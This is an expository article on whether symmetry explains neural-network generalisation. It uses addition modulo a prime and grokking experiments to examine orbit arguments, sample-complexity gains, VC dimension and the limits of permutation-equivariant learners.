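# Symmetry as an explanation of generalisation in neural networks: shifts, relabellings and their limits

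## Groups, invariance and the task of adding modulo a prime

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves some property of the object unchanged. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and a column of figures has the same total in any order. In machine learning, symmetry is a possible explanation of generalisation, which is success on inputs not seen in training. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Matching the examples does not by itself determine the network's outputs for other inputs. But if the correct answers obey a symmetry, and the network has come to obey it too, then each example also determines the outputs for the inputs that the symmetry connects to it.

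Researchers disagree about how much symmetry explains generalisation. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that a task's symmetry is the key driver of generalisation on it. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained a class of learners that failed to generalise from certain symmetric training sets but succeeded once the researchers broke the symmetry.

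Both papers work mostly with addition modulo a prime p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. Hours on a clock face add the same way, with 12 in place of p. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, call the task a canonical problem for studying how networks learn, because it is simple to define but produces complex learning behaviour.

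### Four transformations of one table

For p = 5, the whole task fits in a table of 25 cells. The row gives the first input a, the column gives the second input b, and the cell holds their sum modulo 5.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

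Cell (1,2), in row 1 and column 2, has the answer 3. Here is what four transformations do to it, with all arithmetic modulo 5.

| Transformation | General rule | Example | (1,2) goes to | Answer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing shift | (a,b) → (a+k, b−k) | k = 2 | (3,0) | 3, unchanged |
| Single shift | (a,b) → (a+k, b) | k = 2 | (3,2) | 0, which is 3 + 2 |
| Swap | (a,b) → (b,a) | | (2,1) | 3, unchanged |
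| Multiplication | (a,b) → (ua, ub) | u = 2 | (2,4) | 1, which is 2 × 3 |

The opposing shifts, one for each k from 0 to 4, form a group. A group is a set in which any two elements combine to give an element of the same set. *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) lists the other conditions: the bracketing of a chain of combinations makes no difference, one element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. An opposing shift by 2 and then by 4 is a shift by 6, which is the same as a shift by 1 modulo 5. The shift by 0 is the identity, and a shift by 3 undoes a shift by 2.

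The swap and the identity form a group of two. The multiplications by 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a group of four, in which 3 undoes 2 because 2 × 3 leaves remainder 1. Multiplication by 0 is excluded because it sends every cell to (0,0) and so can't be undone. It matters here that p is prime, because modulo 6, multiplication by 2 sends both 0 and 3 to 0 and can't be undone either.

A group action is a rule for how each element of a group moves the members of a set. The identity must move nothing, and acting with h and then with g must have the same effect as acting once with their combination gh. One group can act in several ways. The numbers 0 to 4 under addition can act on the table by opposing shifts or by single shifts, and on the answers by sending c to c + k. A claim that modular addition "has shift symmetry" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shift and what is being shifted.

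The orbit of a cell is the set of all cells that the group can move it to. Under opposing shifts, the orbit of (1,2) is (1,2), (2,1), (3,0), (4,4) and (0,3), a diagonal that wraps round the table, and all five cells have the answer 3. Anyone who knows that opposing shifts preserve the answer can therefore work out all five answers from one. Under single shifts, the orbit of (1,2) is the whole of column 2, where every answer occurs once. The swap gives orbits of two cells, except on the main diagonal, where each cell (a,a) is its own orbit. Multiplication moves (1,2) to (2,4), (4,3) and (3,1), and leaves (0,0) where it is.

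A function f is invariant under a group if transforming the input leaves the output the same, so that f(g·x) = f(x) for every element g and every input x. Addition modulo 5 is invariant under swapping a and b, and under opposing shifts, which add k to one input and subtract it from the other. A function is equivariant if the output changes in a fixed, matching way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. Addition is equivariant under shifts of a single input, since (a + k) + b = (a + b) + k, and under multiplication of both inputs by a nonzero u, since ua + ub = u(a + b). Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group leaves every output unchanged. Shifting a by j and b by k shifts the answer by j + k, which is 0 for opposing shifts.

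Tomàs and colleagues give modular addition a symmetry group of 2p elements, or ten for p = 5. These are the p opposing shifts and the same shifts combined with the swap. The count holds for transformations that rename the values of each slot separately, with or without exchanging the slots. Suppose a becomes σ(a), b becomes τ(b), and the sum stays the same for every pair. Then σ(a) − a = b − τ(b). The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, so both equal some constant k, and the transformation is an opposing shift. Without this restriction there are far more transformations, because any reshuffling of the cells that share an answer preserves the answer. For p = 5, each answer has five cells, so there are 120⁵ reshufflings across the table, about 25 billion. But describing most of them requires already knowing the answers, so they are useless for predicting an answer.

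### The standard experiment

The usual experiment trains a network on a random fraction of the p² cells in such a table and measures its accuracy on the rest. Each value enters as a one-hot vector, a row of p digits with a single 1 in that value's position. Modulo 5, the sum 1 + 2 = 3 has the input 01000 00100 and the label 00010. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't place 1 nearer to 2 than to 4. Any ordering or circular arrangement of the values that the network learns must come from the labels.

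Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, ran experiments of this type on a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding its table of symbols. Their best-known curve comes from training on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for almost 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. They used the name grokking for this rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training examples perfectly.

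The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For the table that combines rearrangements of five objects, when 25 to 30 per cent of the cells were used for training, removing a further 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves ran close together. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps even when trained on 95 per cent of the cells.

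A much-used set-up for addition comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 cells in the addition table for p = 113, and test accuracy approached 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training data. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov used a simpler two-layer network with one-hot inputs and outputs, and grokking still occurred.

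Most of these experiments use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Nanda and colleagues set it to remove a thousandth of each weight per step, so a weight that the examples did nothing to maintain would halve in about 700 steps. In their set-up, networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, the general name for such restraints. But weight decay is not always necessary, since the million-step curve of Power and colleagues came from a run without it, and Hwang and Park reached perfect test accuracy on modular addition without it by training on 80 per cent of the table. (The delay tends to be short with that much data anyway, so their run is better evidence of whether a network generalises than of when.) All three results fit the reading in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that regularisation helps networks generalise sooner and from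 fewer examples, but that they can generalise without it.

The delay needs a separate explanation, since a symmetry might well account for why the network's late answers are correct without explaining why they come late. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a classical linear method, and that the choice of training settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy as three distinct events, and the gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that there was no unified explanation of grokking as of August 2026.

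### Kernels and features

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a kernel method as one that predicts using a measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel K, which is fixed before any data arrive. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum over the training inputs, λ₁K(x,x₁) + … + λₙK(x,xₙ), and training sets only the weights λ.

A simple kernel on the one-hot table counts the slots in which two cells agree. It gives 2 for a cell and itself, 1 for two different cells in the same row or column, and 0 for all other pairs. The nearest neighbours of (1,2) are therefore the other cells in row 1 and column 2, but none of them shares its answer, 3. The other cells with the answer 3, such as (3,0), score 0 with (1,2).

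Kernel methods matter here because a neural network can behave much like one early in training, before its weights have moved enough to change how it compares inputs. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked how two-layer networks compared inputs during training on modular addition. This hardly changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and then it changed drastically. Training that changes which properties of the input a model responds to, as it did here, is called feature learning. Results about the early regime may not hold beyond it. For example, Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem that explains why very wide networks converge may still fail to explain feature learning.

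Feature learning does not require a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) added a feature-learning step to a kernel method. Their procedure fits the kernel predictor, measures which directions in the input space affect its output most, stretches the inputs along those directions, and fits again. On arithmetic tables modulo 61, the predictor fitted the training examples exactly in every round, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before climbing steeply to 100 per cent. Falling training error therefore cannot explain the climb, which came as the features changed from round to round.

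### Numbers as angles

The useful features for modular addition are angles. A frequency is a whole number k that maps each value x to the angle 2πkx/p on a circle. Modulo 5, frequency 1 places the values 0 to 4 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Frequency 2 doubles the step between consecutive values, placing them at 0, 144, 288, 72 and 216 degrees.

Adding values now amounts to adding angles, and because a full turn changes nothing, the sum is automatically reduced modulo p. For example, modulo 5 and at frequency 1, the values 3 and 4 sit at 216 and 288 degrees. These add to 504 degrees, which is the same as 144 degrees, the angle for 2. One can find the answer by computing cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) for each candidate c. The result is 1 for the correct c and less than 1 for every other, as long as k is not a multiple of p.

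The transformations of the table have simple counterparts on the circle. An opposing shift increases one angle and decreases the other by the same amount, so their sum stays the same, while a single shift changes the sum. Multiplication by u replaces frequency k with frequency uk. Frequencies k and p − k differ only in the direction of travel around the circle, so there are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues found that their trained network used five of them.

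### What can be symmetric

Jegelka and Tahmasebi separate symmetries in data and tasks from symmetries in models. Questions about generalisation need a finer division. A task's symmetry is a property of its correct answers and doesn't depend on the network. For example, a + b stays the same when a and b are swapped. The symmetry of a learner, meaning the whole procedure that turns training data into a predictor, is separate. Mohamadi and colleagues call a learning algorithm equivariant if transforming all the training inputs by T and then predicting at T(x) gives the same result as training on the original inputs and predicting at x. A learner can be equivariant even under renamings that completely destroy the structure of addition.

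A training set is symmetric when the transformation maps it onto itself. For the swap, a set that contains the cell (1,2) must also contain (2,1). A trained network is symmetric when its actual outputs are. With longer sequences, the position code, the numbers that mark where each symbol stands, can also be symmetric if it depends only on the distance between two places. The statistics of text can be symmetric too, as they would be if the number of times two months occur near each other depended only on how many months lie between them.

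An argument about one of these does not by itself apply to another. Addition is invariant under the swap, but a random half of the table will usually contain some cells without their mirror images, and a network that has fitted (1,2) may still get (2,1) wrong. Symmetry in a trained network does not guarantee correct answers either. A network that outputs 0 for every input is invariant under the opposing shifts and the swap, as the task is, but it is wrong on 20 of the 25 cells.

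## What an invariance of the task predicts about unseen cases

Anyone who knows that opposing shifts preserve the sum can fill in a whole diagonal of the table from one cell. The same inference applies to a trained network, and to any group, given three premises:

1. The correct answers are invariant under a group G.
2. The trained network's outputs are invariant under G.
3. The training set contains an example from every orbit of G, and the network fits that example correctly.

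Here f(x) is the correct answer for an input x, and N(x) is the network's output. Any input x lies in the same orbit as some training example x₀, so x = g·x₀ for some g in G. Then N(x) = N(x₀) = f(x₀) = f(x), so the network is right at x. The argument also works for equivariance, as long as the network's outputs transform in the same way as the correct answers.

The reasoning is valid, so any doubt has to fall on the premises. It also leaves open why a network would become invariant.

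### Orbits in the table for p = 113

The strength of the prediction depends on the number of orbits. For p = 113 the table has 12,769 cells, and each further fact about the answers rules out some of the possible tables.

| What is known about the answers | Orbits | Tables that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,769 | 113¹²⁷⁶⁹ |
| The swap leaves them unchanged | 6,441 | 113⁶⁴⁴¹ |
| Opposing shifts leave them unchanged | 113 | 113¹¹³ |
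| Shifting either input by k adds k to them | 1 | 113 |

The swap groups 12,656 cells into pairs and leaves the 113 cells of the main diagonal unpaired, making 6,441 orbits. It doesn't help much with unseen cells. When 30 per cent of the table is used for training, as in the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, an unseen cell off the diagonal has a 30 per cent chance that its mirror image is among the training examples. A network that gave mirror-image cells the same answer and otherwise guessed would get about 31 per cent of these unseen cells right, while the network of Nanda and colleagues got nearly all of them right.

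Opposing shifts divide the table into 113 orbits, one for each possible sum. If cells are drawn at random with replacement, then while k sums are still missing, finding a new one takes 113/k draws on average. Finding all of them takes an average of 113 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/113) draws, or about 600, which is less than 5 per cent of the number of cells in the table. A random 30 per cent of the table contains about 34 examples of each sum, and the chance that any sum is missing is below one in a trillion, so the difficulty of the standard experiment does not come from missing orbits.

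With single shifts added, every cell can be reached from every other, so one example determines the whole table. Given 0 + 0 = 0, shifting the inputs by 40 and 90 adds 130 to the answer, which is 17 modulo 113. But the rule "a shift by k adds k to the answer" already contains addition modulo 113, and the example only supplies the constant c in a + b + c. The opposing shifts contain less of the solution. They only determine which cells have the same value, so the network still has to learn 113 values.

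### When a premise fails

If the network has a symmetry that the task lacks, some errors are unavoidable. An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit, so it can do no better than choose the most common label there, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. Their example is handwritten digits under a half-turn, which leaves 0 and 8 unchanged but exchanges 6 and 9. The error rate is much higher for addition under the wrong group. A network that is invariant under shifts of a alone gives the same answer throughout a column, where each answer occurs once, so it is wrong on 112 of every 113 cells.

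A transformation can also move inputs outside the data distribution, as when it turns a 4 upside down. The orbit argument allows such a symmetry, because there are no correct answers there to contradict it, but does not show that it helps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) hypothesised that such symmetries may help a network learn. Wang and colleagues later showed theoretically that they can also do harm.

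A network can be made invariant in several ways. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, but Jegelka and Tahmasebi point out that this does not guarantee invariance everywhere. Averaging the network's outputs over all transformed copies of an input does guarantee it, whatever the network's weights, but requires one evaluation per group element. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, proved that for rich enough classes of functions no fixed weighted average over fewer copies gives exact invariance, while approximate invariance needs a number of copies that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. In their illustration with 100 rotations, averaging over five random ones came close to exact invariance.

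Approximate invariance is often enough for a classifier, which picks the answer with the highest score. The winner stays the same across an orbit if every score varies by less than half the winner's lead. But Tahmasebi and Weber measure the departure from symmetry as a mean square over all inputs, which can be small even when a few inputs are far off. We can then conclude only that most cases are right, rather than all of them.

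The orbit argument has had at least one precise test. Tomàs and colleagues started their feature-learning kernel with features that encoded only the swap, and trained it on a random half of the table for p = 29. The argument predicts correct answers on the training cells and their mirror images, and gives no reason to expect any others. The kernel was correct on exactly those cells, and it got the unseen diagonal cells, which have no separate mirror image, wrong. When the researchers encoded a different reflection, which sends (a,b) to (b−10, a+10), the set of correct cells changed to match.

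The premise about the training set requires correct examples as well as enough of them. If the only example with the sum 7 has the label 8, an invariant network that fits it is wrong on all 113 cells of that orbit. Images and other continuous inputs usually form infinitely many orbits, so no finite training set can include them all. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) therefore treats an invariant function as a function on the set of orbits. Its error bound depends on how many small patches it takes to cover that set, and it holds only for functions of limited steepness. This condition is needed because symmetry only relates inputs within the same orbit, so generalising from one orbit to another depends on smoothness.

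### Every function has symmetries

So far the group has been given in advance. But any function has a group that makes the premise about the task true, namely all the permutations that send each input to one with the same answer. Addition modulo p has (p!)ᵖ of these permutations, which for p = 113 is a number with more than 20,000 digits.

A table filled at random, with each answer used 113 times, has exactly as many answer-preserving permutations as the addition table. These permutations also divide the cells into 113 orbits of 113 cells, so by the arithmetic above, about 600 random draws would include at least one cell from each orbit. But nobody could complete the random table from 600 of its cells, because the only way to find out which orbit an unseen cell belongs to is to look up its answer.

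Tomàs and colleagues define the symmetry group as all the answer-preserving bijections of the table. That definition gives (p!)ᵖ transformations, but their proof ends with 2p. In the proof, they take for granted that the transformations respect addition. Their count holds only for the narrower class described earlier, the separate relabellings with or without an exchange of the two slots. This class suits one-hot inputs well because each of its members only reorders the digits of the input.

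The narrower class has 2(p!)² members. Among the separate relabellings, only the opposing shifts preserve every sum. If a member exchanges the slots and preserves every sum, following it with the swap gives a separate relabelling that also preserves every sum, which must be an opposing shift. The member is therefore an opposing shift followed by the swap. There are p transformations of each type, or 226 in all for p = 113.

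In the narrower class, the random table almost certainly has no symmetry except the identity. Exchanging two rows preserves the answers only if the rows agree in all 113 columns, and every other candidate needs at least as many coincidences. The two tables therefore have equally many symmetries if all permutations count, but if only the narrower class counts, addition has 226 and the random table has 1. How informative it is to call addition symmetric thus depends almost entirely on which transformations one allows, and anyone who uses symmetry as an explanation has to justify that choice without consulting the answers.

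### How many examples a known symmetry saves

Once the group is fixed, theory can put a figure on its value. The cleanest result is for kernel ridge regression, a kernel method with a penalty on complicated functions. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that with n noisy examples of a smooth invariant function, the error shrinks in proportion to

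(V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s measures the smoothness of the functions, and V and d are the volume and the dimension of the set of orbits. A finite group with |G| elements divides the volume by |G| and leaves the dimension alone. The invariant method with n examples therefore does as well as the ordinary method with n × |G|. They also proved that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

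An infinite group can also lower the dimension. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional, but if the answer doesn't change when the sphere turns about its axis, only latitude matters and d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so ten times as many examples cut the error by a factor of 6.3 instead of 4.6.

Other results qualify the factor of |G|. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that the gain can approach the size of the group as the sample grows, but is smaller for any finite sample. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) studies functions that two-layer networks represent efficiently. It bounds a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on a given sample, and the bound is the same with or without the symmetry. A gain that depends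 on |G| would need further assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

According to *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025), augmentation can be harmful even when the true function is invariant. This can happen if the data favour some orientations over others and the invariant features are strongly correlated with features that are not invariant. Augmentation weakens that correlation, which was useful for prediction on the actual data.

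There are fewer measurements of this gain than theorems about it. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) used points on a ring whose yes-or-no label alternates with the angle, so that rotating a point by 1/n of a circle leaves its label unchanged. It compared an invariant network, which averaged its outputs over the n correct rotations, with a control that averaged over n rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle and a network with no constraint. With n = 12, the invariant network reached 80 per cent accuracy from 400 examples, while the unconstrained one needed 6,400, a 16-fold saving where theory predicts 12-fold.

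The agreement is weaker than it looks, and the experiment doesn't settle how large the gain is. Adly tried sample sizes only in steps of two, and when the experiment was repeated with new random seeds, the invariant network needed 1,600 examples. Over seven group sizes, the saving grew roughly as n to the power 1.28. The predicted power was 1, but the more careful of two 95 per cent intervals for the power runs from −0.63 to 1.72. A rerun with finer steps gave a power of −0.82, with an even wider interval.

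The comparison between correct and incorrect rotations is firmer. The power was 1.97 higher for the correct ones, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26, although both networks did the same amount of averaging. This is good evidence that the match with the task matters and that averaging alone is not enough. Adly also concludes that incorrect rotations are worse than no constraint, but that rests on a single estimate whose interval includes zero.

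Adly's test of augmentation bears on the premise about the network. The network was trained only to make its average output over the rotated copies match the label, and was then tested on single inputs. From n = 4 upwards it never reached 80 per cent accuracy, even with 6,400 examples. When it averaged over rotations in the test as well, it matched the invariant network exactly, because the two were then doing the same computation. The result shows that a network can fit every orbit on average and still be wrong on individual members. It is only weak evidence against ordinary augmentation, which trains the network to be right on each copy separately.

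### A large group can leave a hard problem

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no functions is a common way to check whether a network with infinitely many built-in symmetries generalises as easily as one might expect. It is the largest number m for which some set of m inputs can receive all 2ᵐ patterns of yes and no from functions in the class. If the dimension is finite, a large enough sample guarantees that accuracy on the sample is close to accuracy in general, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If it is infinite, no sample size guarantees this for every distribution.

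For the 113-by-113 table, the class of all yes-or-no functions has VC dimension 12,769. Invariance under the swap reduces it to 6,441, and invariance under opposing shifts reduces it to 113. In each case the dimension equals the number of orbits, because an invariant function can label different orbits independently but must give all inputs in an orbit the same label. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) uses a similar idea in its measures of difficulty, one of which counts only inputs from separate orbits.

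With richer inputs, the number of orbits can grow without limit. Petersen and Sepliarskaia (2022), in *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks*, studied nearly the smallest invariant network possible. It slides a fixed filter over the input in every way the group allows, adds the same number to each result, sets negative values to zero, sums everything, and compares the total with a threshold. Training can change only the added number and the threshold. For a group with n elements, a suitable filter gives a VC dimension of at least log₂n − 2log₂log₂n − 4, and no filter gives more than log₂n + 9log₂log₂n (for n of 16 or more). For a group of about a million elements, those bounds are 8 and 58.

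So within this family the dimension can rise as the group gets larger. For an infinite group, they proved that for every m there is a filter that gives a VC dimension of at least m. In their abstract, they claim an infinite VC dimension for "appropriately chosen" filters, which is slightly stronger than what they proved for any single filter. But a network that learns its filter includes all of these cases, so its VC dimension is infinite.

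This is consistent with an older result of Abu-Mostafa, which Wang and colleagues cite, that an invariant model never has a larger VC dimension than the same model without the constraint. Petersen and Sepliarskaia instead compare different groups, and a larger group comes with richer inputs and a different class of functions. Their theorem shows that a larger group does not necessarily make learning easier, since even an infinite group can leave infinitely many orbits that the network can label arbitrarily.

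### Is symmetry necessary, and is it enough?

In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) trained networks on different rules for carrying digits. They also make a much stronger claim for symmetry, that "radical generalization" is possible if and only if the unknown function is equivariant to some known symmetry. By "radical generalization" they mean extrapolation far beyond the training distribution that requires more than surface correlations.

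The "only if" is hard to defend as it stands. If the group in Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem contains only the identity, the theorem gives the ordinary rate for smooth functions, and the error still goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The test inputs there come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so this generalisation arguably isn't radical. A stronger counterexample is a polynomial of degree four, such as x⁴ + x³, whose graph has no mirror symmetry and never repeats. Anyone who knows the degree can work out the whole function from its values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then compute its value at 1,000. The limit on the degree makes it possible to extrapolate to any distance.

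The claim can be made true by letting the output transform in any way that fits, but it is then empty. For positive x, the function x⁴ + x³ never takes the same value twice, so any transformation of x determines a matching transformation of the output. For doubling, the matching transformation takes an output y, finds the x that produced it, doubles that x, and applies the function again. This makes the function equivariant under doubling by construction, and the same is true of every one-to-one function on the positive numbers. But nobody can calculate the matching transformation without already knowing the function. This is the triviality objection applied to equivariance. Dawes and colleagues do qualify the sentence before their claim, saying that extrapolation without equivariance is impossible "at least on the basis of group-theoretic structure alone". With that restriction the "only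 if" is true, but it no longer excludes routes that don't use groups.

The "if" is open to a problem that Dawes and colleagues raise in a footnote, Saul Kripke's puzzle about following a rule. Kripke imagined a function, "quus", that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their record fits both functions equally well, so we can't tell from it which one they were following. The table modulo 113 has the same problem on a large scale. After training on 30 per cent of it, about 8,900 cells are unseen, and the number of different tables that agree with every training example is 113 to the power of roughly 8,900.

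If the invariance under opposing shifts is known, only one of those tables is left. But the examples can't establish the invariance. Two cells with the same sum and different answers would refute it, while 34 matching answers for every sum would also appear if the pattern broke down in the cells not yet examined. Dawes and colleagues reply that their axioms make the assumptions explicit, and they concede that this may not solve Kripke's problem. That seems right, since the extrapolation follows from the symmetry, but their claim assumes that the symmetry is known, and the data leave that open.

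Training a network produces one particular table, even though more than one fits the examples. The architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure must therefore determine which one.

### Three tests for an explanation

For a symmetry to explain why a network generalises, it should therefore pass three tests:

1. One can specify the allowed transformations without knowing the answers to the unseen cases.
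2. Something identifiable in the learner or its training makes the network's outputs respect the symmetry.
3. Changing that thing changes which unseen cases the network gets right, or how many examples it needs.

The answer-preserving permutations of a random table fail the first test, because one has to read the table to write them down. Adly's rotations do well on all three tests. Geometry specifies them, averaging enforces them, and using the wrong angle raises the number of examples needed, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The kernel that Tomàs and colleagues started with a chosen reflection passes all three more clearly, because a different reflection changed which answers were right, as predicted.

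In both of those experiments, however, a researcher built in the symmetry. The usual network for modular addition starts with random weights and one-hot inputs, and nothing in those inputs distinguishes the 113 opposing shifts from the rest of the (113!)² separate relabellings. If such a network comes to respect the shifts, it must have learned them from the training examples, combined with some preference in how it learns.

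## Learners that treat every relabelling alike

One-hot inputs and random starting weights hide the opposing shifts among the other separate relabellings. They also make the learning procedure symmetric, in that training does equally well on average whatever names the input values have. This is a symmetry of the learner, not of addition, and under some conditions it prevents generalisation.

A learner is permutation-equivariant if it is equivariant, as defined earlier, under every renaming of the input values. This means that renaming the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. If the starting weights are random, only the probability distribution of the predictions has to stay the same. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) states this condition for any group of transformations, building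 on earlier work by Andrew Ng.

A learner can have a symmetry that the networks it trains lack. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, give the example of a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Rotating the input to such a network usually changes its output. But if the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and gradient descent trains the network, rotating all the training and test data together makes no difference on average.

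### Why the names make no difference

Mohamadi and colleagues analysed a two-layer network for adding a and b modulo p. Each hidden unit has one weight for every value of a and one for every value of b. The one-hot input for (a,b) selects two of these weights, and the unit adds them and squares the sum. The output layer combines the squares into p scores, one for each possible answer.

Suppose someone renames the values of a, so that 1 becomes 4, for example, and rearranges the network's weights to match. The rearranged network gives the renamed inputs the same scores that the original network gave the original inputs. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each weight's change, rearranges in the same way, so the two networks still match after one training step, and therefore after any number. The rearranged starting weights are also as likely as the original ones, because all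 the weights are drawn independently from one distribution. Training is therefore permutation-equivariant. The proof extends to weight decay and to Adam, a widely used optimiser. It also extends to renaming the answers, because each answer has its own output weights.

This is the addition table modulo 5 after an arbitrary renaming of its rows, columns and answers:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
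| **0** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **2** | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **3** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

There are 120 ways to rename the rows, 120 for the columns and 120 for the answers, or 1,728,000 combinations. Of these, 100 leave the addition table unchanged: those that shift either input, multiply everything by a nonzero number, and adjust the answers to match. Dividing by 100 gives 17,280 different tables. If the training cells are a random sample, a learner that is equivariant in inputs and answers has the same expected accuracy on all of them.

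*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten random relabellings of addition modulo 97. The relabelled tables look like noise, and one of them, written as a polynomial in a and b, has 9,118 terms. Yet in all 30 runs the network fitted its training cells and later generalised, with a median test accuracy of 100 per cent. The controls were random Latin squares, tables in which every answer occurs once in each row and column, as it does in addition. All 24 controls ended with test accuracy below 0.14 per cent, whereas random guessing would give about 1 per cent. Since the relabelling had destroyed the usual order of the numbers, the network's success on addition evidently doesn't depend on that order.

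### The cost of learning every renamed table

A permutation-equivariant learner that can learn addition can also learn every renamed version of it. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) turns this into a general lower bound. To learn one target, an equivariant learner needs at least as many examples as the best possible learner needs for the whole class of transformed targets.

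Li and colleagues use a trivial task to show how much rotation equivariance can worsen generalisation. Each input has d entries, of which one is +1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero entry. A rotation-equivariant learner's predictions can depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. If the nonzero entry is in a position that didn't occur in training, the input is at right angles to every training input, whichever sign the entry has. The learner therefore treats both signs alike and is wrong on half of such inputs. After d/2 examples, at least half the positions are still missing, so the error rate is at least 25 per cent.

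Modular addition could be learnable from fairly few examples. With p = 113 there are about 10⁵⁴⁷ renamed tables, and each example gives one of 113 answers, so in principle 267 examples might be enough to single out one table. A learner that searches all the renamed tables and picks at random among those that fit its examples is permutation-equivariant. For any fixed level of accuracy, it needs a number of examples proportional to p log p, which is a vanishing share of the p² cells as p grows. So equivariance alone doesn't mean that a learner needs a constant fraction of the table.

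The search would take impossibly long, and equivariance can also make a task take too long to learn. Abbe and Boix-Adserà studied the sum of d signs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8. They proved that a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights can't learn this sum from noisy labels in time polynomial in d, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. Such a learner is equivariant to flipping signs, so to learn the sum it would also have to be able to learn it with an unknown set of the signs reversed. The result covers ordinary training, including any feature learning. Whether a learner's symmetry is harmful therefore depends on how hard this larger class of tasks is.

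### What changes when the kernel is fixed

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that permutation-equivariant kernel methods need to train on a constant fraction of the table. With fewer examples, their expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that scores every answer zero.

The first step of the proof is that, because the learner is equivariant, its expected error on addition equals its average error over all the renamed tables. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the functions K(x,x₁), …, K(x,xₙ). The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so these functions are the same for every renamed table, and only the weights can differ. With n examples and p scores for each cell, there are np weights.

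That is too few. One can write a table as a list of p³ entries, one for each combination of a cell and a possible answer, with a 1 for each of the p² correct combinations and 0 elsewhere. The renamed tables spread almost evenly over the p³ dimensions of this list. Apart from a constant background score, each adjustable weight can account for only about 1/p of a cell on average. The np weights together account for about n cells, which is no more than the number of training examples. In exact terms, the share of the zero predictor's error that remains is at least

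1 − 1/p − (n/p²)e^(2/(p−1)).

For p = 113, with 30 per cent of the table used for training, this is 69 per cent. The unseen cells make up 70 per cent of the table, so a kernel method that fits its training cells exactly does hardly better on the unseen ones than a method that gives every answer a score of 1/113. Halving the error would require training on at least 48 per cent of the table.

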